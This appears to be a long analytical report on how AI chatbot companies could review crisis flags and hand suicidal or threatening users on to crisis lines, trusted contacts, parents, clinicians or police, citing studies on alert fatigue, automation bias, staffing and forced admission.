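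A particular type of crisis can be very rare even in a queue where crises in general are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied this kind of search using a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers who mostly read about suicide might similarly overlook a user who is planning to hurt someone else.

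One cause may be wandering attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. But all of these studies used visual searches. Reviewers have to interpret what a person means, so the low-prevalence effect could be larger or smaller in their work.

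### False alarms in schools

Thousands of US school districts use software to look for signs of self-harm or violence in what students write on school accounts and devices. In Lawrence, Kansas, one such program, Gaggle, sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to records the Associated Press obtained for its investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

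Gaggle says that trained staff check flagged material before a school sees it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, though a lawsuit by students alleges that the company outsources this work. Most of the alerts that reached schools were false alarms, even if a person did check each one. Companies rarely publish how many flags their staff see and dismiss, so it is impossible to tell whether the checkers were tired, rushed or just cautious.

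About four alerts a day should not overwhelm a school district, but each false alarm can do serious harm. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke in a chat with classmates. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. The figures do not show how many of those students were in real danger.

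Officials in Lawrence say the software also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They adjusted its settings to reduce false alarms, and the district later replaced it with another monitoring program, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). The Knight Institute, which has sued over school surveillance, points out that the Associated Press found no independent research confirming the industry's claims to have saved thousands of lives.

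### How many reviewers a company needs

The table shows the staff needed for every million weekly users if a review takes ten minutes and each reviewer reads conversations for 40 hours a week.

| | Flags per week | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity 0.85 | 151,155 | 25,200 | 630 |
| Specificity 0.98 | 21,350 | 3,560 | 89 |
| Specificity 0.98, then a second check | 2,240 | 370 | 9 |

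These figures are minimums, because reviewers don't spend every paid hour reading. If training, breaks and leave take up a quarter of the week, the 89 reviewers become 119. For a chatbot with a billion weekly users, every figure is a thousand times larger, and the company would need more than 9,000 reviewers even with the second check.

The calculation also assumes that flags arrive evenly through the week. With 21,350 flags a week, an average of 127 arrive each hour. A team of 22 reviewers on duty at all times can handle 132 an hour, which is enough for the average rate but not for peaks. Suppose flags arrive at twice the average rate for four hours every night, and more slowly for the rest of the day. The queue then grows by about 122 an hour during the peak and reaches 489 by the end. Someone flagged at that point waits 3.7 hours, and the queue takes another 16 hours to clear. Nearly two-thirds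 of all flags wait more than an hour.

OpenAI has set a one-hour target for human review. In this example, starting every review within that time would take about 34 reviewers on duty during the peak and for most of the following hour. Some of them would have little to do if they stayed for the rest of the day, so a company that keeps its reviewers constantly busy will miss the target at night.

A small team needs spare capacity even without a nightly peak, because flags sometimes arrive close together by chance. If flags arrive at random and a single reviewer takes ten minutes on average, with some reviews longer than others, the standard queueing model gives an average wait of 10 × u/(1 − u) minutes, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The average wait is 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80% and 90 minutes at 90%.

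### Sending reviewers fewer flags

Raising specificity helps the most, because it shortens the queue and makes real crises a larger share of it. However, it also means missing more crises, unless the company raises specificity by fixing faulty rules. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients. The alert relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general list of problems instead of the reason for the current admission, and it gave the nurse no action to take. A chatbot's classifier would make a similar mistake if it flagged every user who mentioned past depression.

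Reviewers' dismissals can show which rules to fix. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the types of alert that doctors usually override for good reason, such as those about drug allergies. But a company should check a sample of dismissed flags before removing a rule, because tired reviewers may also have dismissed real crises.

Ranking flags by urgency changes who waits, though the total work stays the same. If the system rates a fifth of the flags as urgent, about 51 urgent flags arrive each hour during the nightly peak. The team can handle 132 flags an hour, so reviewers can start on almost all the urgent ones within minutes. The other users wait longer, up to about 4.4 hours. They include anyone whose crisis the system has underrated, so the company also needs to limit how long a low-ranked case can wait. Hospitals have tried grading alerts in a similar way, but *Integrating clinical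 decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports only that single-site studies have shown it to be feasible.

Repeated alerts are an attractive place to cut because they are so common. In the study by Ancker and colleagues, about a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had received about the same patient within a year. The simplest remedy is to silence further alerts about a person for some time after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing sepsis alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, though their positive predictive value (PPV) would stay low.

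Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours made the model much worse at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably because patients who later developed sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which silenced the alert they needed. A chatbot user might likewise trigger a false alarm with a dark joke in the afternoon and then write about a plan that evening.

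A company can avoid this by merging alerts instead of muting them. The system would add each new flag to the user's existing case, so one reviewer sees the whole history. It would also move the case up the queue if the danger seemed to have grown. This could prevent most of the repeated reading without hiding the later message, although the sepsis studies did not test it.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

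Shorter shifts should help if attention wanders or tiredness affects judgement, but the evidence is indirect. The radiologists whose specificity fell during the morning were reading mammograms, so their results don't show when a crisis reviewer should stop. In a survey described in the 2026 review of prescribing alerts, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The survey relied on nurses' own reports and cannot show that the alerts caused the problem. A crisis reviewer who spent ten minutes on each case would read 48 conversations in eight hours. A company could find a sensible limit for its own reviewers by measuring how their accuracy changes through a shift.

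To measure accuracy, the company needs cases with known answers. Airport security already uses a system that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener that the image was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studied whether adding known cases also helps people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for two rare letters among similar shapes. They found 75.6% of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, and 68.0% without them. False alarms did not rise significantly.

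The seeded cases seemed to work by making targets feel more common, which led people to look for the right features. But when all the seeded cases contained one kind of target, a particular letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. A company that seeds only explicit statements of suicidal intent may therefore not help its reviewers detect users who are guarded, or users who threaten someone else.

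Seeding also adds work. In the first experiment, the researchers added 50 seeded cases to every 250 real ones. At that rate, a team that reads 21,350 flags a week would have to read another 4,270 and would need about 18 more reviewers. Fewer seeded cases might be enough, especially if the main aim is to measure accuracy. The system would also have to prevent a notice from going to a real person's family when a reviewer correctly escalates an invented case.

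Several other remedies have failed in the laboratory. People still missed rare targets when researchers made them wait before answering, divided the image into two parts or showed them which areas they had not yet looked at. Having two people search has given mixed results, and having two reviewers read every flag would double the work. These findings suggest that a company should not expect much from requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each case.

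### When reviewers accept whatever the machine tells them

Showing reviewers why the system flagged a conversation should save them time. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* lists unclear information among the conditions that lead doctors to ignore or misread alerts. But a persuasive explanation can lead a reviewer to accept the system's mistake. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it.

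*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
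|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion misled them.

Explanations may not solve the problem. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when the AI's advice was consistently biased. Adding image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can occasionally make people trust wrong advice more.

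People do not always defer to AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice and mainly trusted their own judgement. But in the paper's own pilot study, mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations, even though on average they trusted those less than the correct ones.

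The accuracy of the flags probably affects which mistake reviewers make. Reviewers learn to dismiss flags when 14 of 15 are false, and to approve them when a second model has already "confirmed" each case and is nearly always right. A company that improves its classifier could therefore replace alert fatigue with automation bias. A reviewer could then notify a parent because the system recommended it, or close a case because the system rated the danger as low. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

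One precaution is to show reviewers the user's own words first, with the passages that triggered the flag highlighted, and to reveal the system's rating only after they have recorded their own. *From model failure to system harm* cites a related method that reduces automation bias by withholding some of the AI's recommendations. Seeded cases can also help if some of them carry a wrong rating, because a reviewer who accepts every rating will fail them. The paper also cites work arguing that a clinician can't provide meaningful oversight without the knowledge, time and authority to overrule the system. A reviewer with ten minutes per case and a long queue may not have enough time.

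### The toll on reviewers

Studies of alert fatigue measure how many alerts people miss or dismiss, but not how reading about suicide and violence all day affects them. Reducing false alarms may make this reading harder on reviewers. At a PPV of 6.5%, a reviewer who reads 48 flagged conversations in a shift sees about three real crises, compared with about 26 at a PPV of 55%.

The second check barely changes the number of real crises that reach the team, but it reduces the number of reviewers needed from 89 to 9. If a company cut its staff that far, each reviewer would handle more than 130 real crises a week instead of about 15. Those few people would bear nearly all of the distress of this work, often without learning whether the person they tried to help survived.

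The company could instead use part of the saving to limit reviewers' exposure to flagged conversations. If they spent half their time on these conversations and the rest on other work or recovery, the company would need about 19 people per million users, still far fewer than 89. Each would read about 65 real crises a week, which may still be too many. Reviewers also need someone to talk to after a bad case and the freedom to stop reading for the day without missing a quota.

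## Choosing who receives the case

When a reviewer concludes that a user is in danger, somebody has to receive the case. The possible recipients differ in what they can do, how fast they can do it and whether the user has agreed to involve them.

| Recipient | What they can do | How fast | Who consents | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | Talk, plan for safety, call emergency services | Usually under a minute by phone, longer by text | The user, by making contact | The user never makes contact |
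| Person the user has named | Phone, visit, stay with the user | Within an hour or so, if they see the message | The user, in advance | They don't know what to do |
| Parent | Stay with the child, arrange care | Unknown | The family, by linking accounts | The parent is part of the problem |
| Treating clinician | Reassess the patient, change treatment | Depends on who is on call | The patient, in advance | Nobody reads the alert in time |
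| Police | Find the user, take them to hospital | Depends on knowing the location | Nobody | Violence, forced admission, later silence |

### What crisis lines can do

The US 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 independent centres, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Suicide Prevention* (2026). Counsellors answer calls, texts and online chats at any hour. They can help a person plan how to stay safe, connect them with local services and call emergency services. They also talk to people who are worried about someone else, so a parent or friend who receives an alert can ask them for advice.

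Most suicidal people who call the 988 Lifeline think it helps. For *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their call. Almost 98% said the call had helped them, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least to some extent. About 41% had thought about suicide again since the call.

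The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how these people would have fared without the call. Counsellors also did not invite callers who needed emergency services, which probably excluded many of those in the greatest danger.

Other studies measured distress directly. In one that Gould and colleagues summarise, callers to eight centres rated their hopelessness, psychological pain and intent to die at the start and end of the call, and all three fell. Hopelessness and pain kept falling over the following weeks, but intent to die did not. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed nine studies of telephone lines in several countries, and all nine found less suicidal distress after the call. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, because people tend to call at their worst moment.

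Results are less positive for online chat, which is closer to what a chatbot user is doing. Two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service said it had helped, and nearly half felt less suicidal afterwards. The gap between phone and chat may be partly due to how the responses were collected, since chat users filled in an automated survey while callers spoke to an interviewer.

There is also some evidence that 988 prevents deaths. According to PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*, researchers found fewer suicides among young people than they had expected. The gap was larger in the ten states where calls had increased the most, and the reduction was smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to use the line. There was no similar change in England, but England already had a crisis line, Samaritans, so that comparison tests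 the effect of launching 988 more than the effect of having a crisis line at all. AJMC (2026), a US healthcare news outlet, points out that states where more people used 988 may also have started other mental health programmes.

It is unclear how often 988 sends emergency services to people who have not agreed to it. The 2016 study's figure of about a quarter covers only callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk, so the share of all callers must be much lower. The government tracks the line's capacity mainly by volume, answer rates and waiting times, which don't show how often people are sent help without their agreement. A chatbot company therefore can't promise users that contacting 988 will never lead to a police visit.

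### Whether crisis lines could absorb the referrals

In September 2025, people contacted 988 about 673,000 times by call, text or chat, or roughly 157,000 times a week. Suppose a tenth of the roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning each week live in the United States. If each of them contacted 988 once a week, its traffic would almost double. If one in ten did, total traffic would rise by about 10%, but if they all texted, the number of texts would rise by more than half.

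The line has also had the most trouble keeping up with texts. Between July 2022 and September 2025, the monthly average wait stayed between 31 and 39 seconds for calls but ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for texts. Officials linked a rise in text waits in mid-2024 to a surge in messages. Text conversations last longer than calls, and some states do not staff their text service around the clock. National backup centres therefore answered 58% of texts over the period, and their counsellors know less about services near the user.

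National averages also hide large differences between states. In September 2025, the share of calls that counsellors answered ranged from about 57% to 100%. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed said it was hard to recruit or keep staff. AJMC reports an estimate that funding is too low to meet demand in nearly half of US states. A company that suddenly sent many more users to 988 could lengthen the wait for everyone else unless somebody paid for more counsellors.

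Few people in distress have used 988. In a 2023 survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, 47% of US adults with serious recent psychological distress had heard of 988, but only 6% had used it for themselves. A referral would have to overcome whatever had kept the others from calling.

### A person the user has named

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult ChatGPT user choose another adult whom the company may alert if the user seems to be in danger of self-harm. OpenAI describes the following steps:

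1. The user adds one person in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user and encourages them to get in touch with the contact first.
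5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, ideally in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It asks them to check in and links to expert advice on how to talk about self-harm, but includes no transcript.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. A user who sees the warning in step 4 could presumably remove the contact before the reviewers finish.

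A friend can do things a crisis line cannot, such as going to the user's home and staying the night. The user has also agreed to the friend's involvement. But an hour may be too long in the most urgent cases. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) cites research suggesting that most people who die by suicide plan it only very briefly. The friend may also be asleep when the message arrives.

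Trusted Contact does nothing for users who have not set it up, and many may not know it exists. A producer working on NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026) opened her first ChatGPT account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it either. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company also said that adoption was good but gave no figures.

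A crisis is a bad time to suggest that a user add a contact, because the contact then has to receive and accept an invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple but thought they might be harder to follow if she were very upset. People in her organisation's focus groups had asked for a similar feature.

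Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about Trusted Contact for people who have never told anyone they are suicidal. They often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, so they may not want to name anyone. She also said a chatbot can't reproduce the way a trained clinician helps a patient choose someone. Trusted Contact may therefore work best for people who already have support and are used to asking for it.

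### Parents

ChatGPT's parental alerts follow a similar process but go to a parent who has linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI says parents cannot read the conversations. The alerts arrive by email, text message or push notification and contain only the information parents need to keep the teenager safe.

A parent has more authority than a friend and can take a child to a doctor or stay home from work. But some teenagers are in crisis because of something at home, or because they fear how their parents would react to a secret. Even an alert without details could force a conversation that makes matters worse.

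Those teenagers need a recipient outside the family. The 988 service for LGBTQ+ young people received 69,571 contacts in June 2025, its last full month before closing. Congress has since restored the funding, but in March 2026 officials were still working out how to meet the requirement.

The alerts may also fail to arrive. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) says that a campaign group tested ChatGPT with simulated children and found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis. The group says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is not a neutral tester, but the result resembles the failures that the Los Angeles Times covered in October. Missed alerts can themselves cause harm if parents rely on the system and watch their child less closely.

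### A treating clinician

General-purpose chatbots usually cannot contact a user's clinician. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering how to build a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, ideally before a crisis became acute, but warned that this would take time.

A handoff is easier to arrange in a service that already has clinicians, such as an online therapy company or a clinic that gives patients a chatbot to use between appointments. At the first appointment, the patient could agree on what the chatbot may pass on and when. An alert would go to whoever is on duty as well as the patient's own therapist, who might be on holiday. The clinician on duty could read the flagged messages alongside the patient's notes, including any earlier suicide attempts, and phone the patient. If the clinic closes at night, it would need an agreement with a crisis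 line or another service to cover those hours.

Such a route could reach many people in crisis, though probably not most of them. Of the suicidal callers Gould and colleagues interviewed, 44.6% were already seeing a mental health professional. People in treatment also seem more willing to accept further help. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers to the US crisis line whom counsellors had referred to health care. Among callers already in treatment, 76.7% followed through, compared with 26.1% of the others. The review rates the study's risk of bias as high.

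Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her therapist. Her conversations with the chatbot ran to nearly 1,800 pages, according to NPR. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. With an alert from the chatbot, her therapist could have learned what she was hiding. However, she would have had to agree to the arrangement, and a patient who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist may well refuse.

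### Police and threats to others

OpenAI cites privacy as its reason for not reporting self-harm to the police, but privacy alone does not explain why it reports some threats against other people, which appear in equally private conversations. A stronger reason for the distinction is that the possible victim of an attack has not accepted the risk and usually doesn't know about it. In a case of self-harm, a police visit might save or hurt the same person.

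Before OpenAI reports a threat, trained staff read the flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They pass the more serious cases on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, but the shooter still used ChatGPT through a second one. OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and disclosed it in its letter to the Canadian government.

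Besides making its criteria for police reports more flexible, OpenAI promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also recheck previously flagged cases, but a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, says the two sides reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI over the shooting, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

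OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference the new criteria made. If OpenAI also reported one in a thousand of the 1.5 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning each week, it would make 1,500 more referrals a week, about 100 times the current number.

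Geist argues that companies should have to disclose their standards for reporting users and publish the number of reports every year. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A count of referrals would be more useful alongside the number in which police found a real danger.

Less is known about other companies. In the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within six weeks, one of whom had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa adds that the company had published no threshold for making such reports. Companies appear to agree more about self-harm, since Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed such cases to the police.

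### Police visits and forced admission

A police visit to someone who may be suicidal, often called a welfare check, can end in forced admission to a psychiatric hospital. A man in the Pittsburgh area told PublicSource, a local news outlet, that several police cars arrived and officers handcuffed him. An officer then applied to have him admitted, and he spent nearly two weeks in hospital. PublicSource concluded that the experience had both helped and harmed him.

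One man's account cannot show what usually happens. Comparing people who were admitted with people who were not is also misleading, because doctors admit those who seem sicker. Emanuel and colleagues avoided this problem in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The next available emergency doctor evaluates each patient there, so which doctor a patient gets is close to random. Some doctors admitted about 64% of the people they evaluated, while others admitted 93%. By comparing the patients of doctors who admitted more often with those of doctors who admitted less often, the researchers could estimate how admission affected borderline patients, whom some doctors would admit and others would release.

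For patients whose cases were borderline, forced admission nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, adding 1.0 percentage points to a base of 1.1%. It also added 2.6 points to the 3.3% chance of being charged with a violent crime.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), the researchers' summary of their study, estimates that 43% of the people evaluated were borderline cases. After admission, their earnings fell and more of them used homeless shelters for the first time. They were not significantly more likely to take their medication or attend outpatient care. Losing work or housing may therefore have outweighed the benefits of treatment.

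These are preliminary results from one county, and they do not apply to people whom nearly every doctor would admit. They also don't measure the effect of the police visit, because police generally take people to hospital for evaluation whether or not a doctor admits them. Police officers initiated only 22.5% of the cases, too few for the researchers to draw separate conclusions about those cases.

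A larger study suggests that the benefit of hospital admission depends on how recently someone has attempted suicide. *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, whose abstract appears in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering* (2024), covered 196,610 visits by US veterans to emergency or urgent care. Overall, 11.9% of those admitted and 12.0% of those not admitted attempted suicide within a year. But for veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission lowered the risk by 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on their diagnosis. The researchers estimated that admission reduced the risk for 28.1% of patients and increased it for 24.0%. The study covered psychiatric admission in general, so it does not isolate the effect of force.

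A chatbot company would often be unsure how much danger a user was in, so the users it reported to the police for suicidal thoughts would probably include many borderline cases, for whom forced admission looks most harmful. But a user who has just attempted suicide may need an ambulance for physical injuries, and the veterans' results suggest that psychiatric admission may help too.

### Privacy and the risk that users stop talking

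Any escalation beyond a referral costs the user some privacy, since a reviewer reads the conversation even if no alert follows.

The police may also learn about a user by asking the AI company. Under its policy on government data requests, OpenAI (2026) may disclose user data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The policy does not limit this to danger from other people, so it could cover a missing person who may be suicidal. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026, but does not show how many concerned suicide.

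Users who know about these possibilities may stop mentioning suicide. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people turn to chatbots partly because they feel like a burden to others and a chatbot does not judge them. A chatbot that might call the police would lose some of that appeal.

The evidence that people would stop talking is indirect. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that unwanted admission may damage trust in health care, but they did not measure trust. They cite a study in which patients who felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide later, though those patients may already have been more ill. Neither the suggestion nor the study shows how chatbot users would respond to a notice sent to a friend.

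An invented example shows how many people would have to stop disclosing suicidal thoughts to cancel the benefit of such notices. Suppose 100 people tell a chatbot they are suicidal, and its reply and a crisis line number help ten of them. Notifying a contact as well would raise that to 15. If the notices led a third of the people to stop disclosing, about 67 would remain, and the chatbot would help 15% of them, or ten people, the same number as without notices. If more than a third stopped disclosing, the notices would do net harm.

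Users are probably less likely to stop confiding in an AI system if they can choose who receives their case. Someone who dislikes Trusted Contact can leave it off and keep talking to ChatGPT as before. Users can't opt out of a policy of reporting suicidal users to the police, so it could discourage people from confiding in ChatGPT even if the company would never have reported them.

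## Making the transfer, and what to do when the user refuses it

After a company chooses who should receive a case, the user and that person still have to make contact. Many users never act on a referral, and even in a warm transfer, users can decline or leave before a human answers.

### Why referrals often fail

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline offers an anonymous online test of suicidal thoughts, which about 3,800 people take each month. Around 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline, according to Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. These people had already gone to a suicide prevention website, so a chatbot user who came for another reason may be even less likely to follow a link.

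Handoffs from hospitals to follow-up care often fail too. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that only 35% of patients attend a follow-up appointment within a week of discharge, and 55% within a month.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems about why they had turned to a chatbot for emotional support instead of a person. Just over half had thought about suicide in the past year. The most common reason, chosen by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone else. Respondents also feared judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%), could not afford professional help (30.7%), or thought their problem was not serious enough for it (27.7%).

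About one in five participants (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One, if hospitalized, would have had nobody to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease. The questionnaire listed more personal reasons than practical ones, which may have biased the results, but 71.3% of participants were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. A crisis line number helps people who don't know where to turn much more than people who know but are afraid to ask for help.

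This may be why referrals had so little visible effect in the survey. Nearly all participants whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support approved of the suggestion, but those who received it more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. But people with close friends may get that suggestion more often and act on it more easily, so the survey cannot show that the suggestion caused the contact.

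### Asking what stands in the way

If specific worries keep people from calling, a chatbot could ask about those worries and answer them. Researchers call this a barrier reduction intervention. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested one in Koko, an anonymous peer support app.

The app's classifiers and moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and all of them saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked a randomly chosen half how likely they were to use those services. Only 21.8% of those asked said "very likely". The rest of that half saw a menu of common worries and could tap one to read a short reply. Of the users shown the menu, 53.1% said they just wanted to chat, 42.5% did not want the police involved, and 30.7% said their thoughts were too intense.

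Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services, and only 41.3% replied. Among them, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions said yes, compared with 39.8% of the other group. If none of the people who didn't reply used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and one more person would have used a service for every 23 who got the extra questions.

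The outcome is also self-reported. Among users who had told the app they were not in crisis, 40.7% of those who later replied said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had in fact been in crisis. Some may also have answered carelessly, which would cast doubt on the other answers. Morris is a co-founder of Koko.

Van der Burgt and colleagues tried a similar approach with 1,222 visitors to the Dutch helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to call. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. Half then read a message written for that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the rest read general advice. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who read the tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others, a difference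 that could easily be due to chance. Those who read the tailored message did rate their likelihood of making contact later slightly higher, at an average of 2.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55 for the others, after both groups had started at about 2.4.

The two trials may not conflict. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was holding them back, whereas in Koko only one group did. If the question itself prompts people to reconsider, the Dutch trial could not have detected that effect. In Koko, it made no difference which replies users read, which fits this explanation. However, one trial measured an immediate click and the other a later report, so the difference in results may also come from what they measured.

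The layout of the page may also matter. About a third of each Dutch group clicked through when the final page had only two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". The usual rate is 10%, and the trial had excluded the people keenest to call. People who volunteer for a study and finish it are not typical visitors, but offering a simple choice at the right moment takes little effort.

Repeating the intervention may not help. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, 2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. An automated tool appeared whenever someone rated their intent to die above 1 out of 10. It appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded 87% of the time, but none of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. They mostly said that the services would not help, they wanted to handle things alone, or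 it would take too much time or effort. Because the threshold was so low, many of these people may not have needed a crisis line at that moment.

A chatbot's reassurances to a worried user have to be true. Koko told people who feared the police that emergency visits follow fewer than 1% of calls. But when counsellors on the US line judged a caller to be at imminent risk, they sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration about a quarter of the time. The 1% figure therefore understates the chance of a visit for callers in the most danger. A chatbot could instead say that counsellors usually try to agree on a plan first, but may send help if they believe someone is about to die.

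### Connecting the user directly

Not everyone wants a warm transfer, though it seems the obvious remedy for referrals that don't lead to help. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The favourite reply was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Participants were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% ranking it last.

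The researchers also calculated a score, from −3 to +3, for how much each participant preferred replies that gave crisis resources or a human connection over replies that continued the conversation. The average was +1.30 for participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those with such thoughts, and +0.07 for those with two or more signs of risk.

The people at highest risk were therefore close to indifferent rather than opposed. The score also combines crisis line numbers with human connection, so we can't tell from it how opinions on connection alone varied with risk. Participants were also judging an imagined conversation, and someone in a real crisis might want a human more or less than they expected.

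Still, a company that connected every user automatically would be imposing on many of them the option they liked least. Asking first costs a few seconds. A transfer might then go like this:

1. The chatbot explains why it is concerned and offers a counsellor by text or phone. It says who the counsellor works for, how long the wait is and what they will be able to see.
2. If the user agrees, the chatbot drafts a short note for the counsellor, and the user can correct it or remove things.
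3. The system checks that a counsellor is free before it moves the user anywhere.
4. The counsellor joins in the same window, and the chatbot stays until the user has replied to them.
5. If the counsellor doesn't arrive or the connection drops, the chatbot resumes the conversation, says what happened and offers another route.

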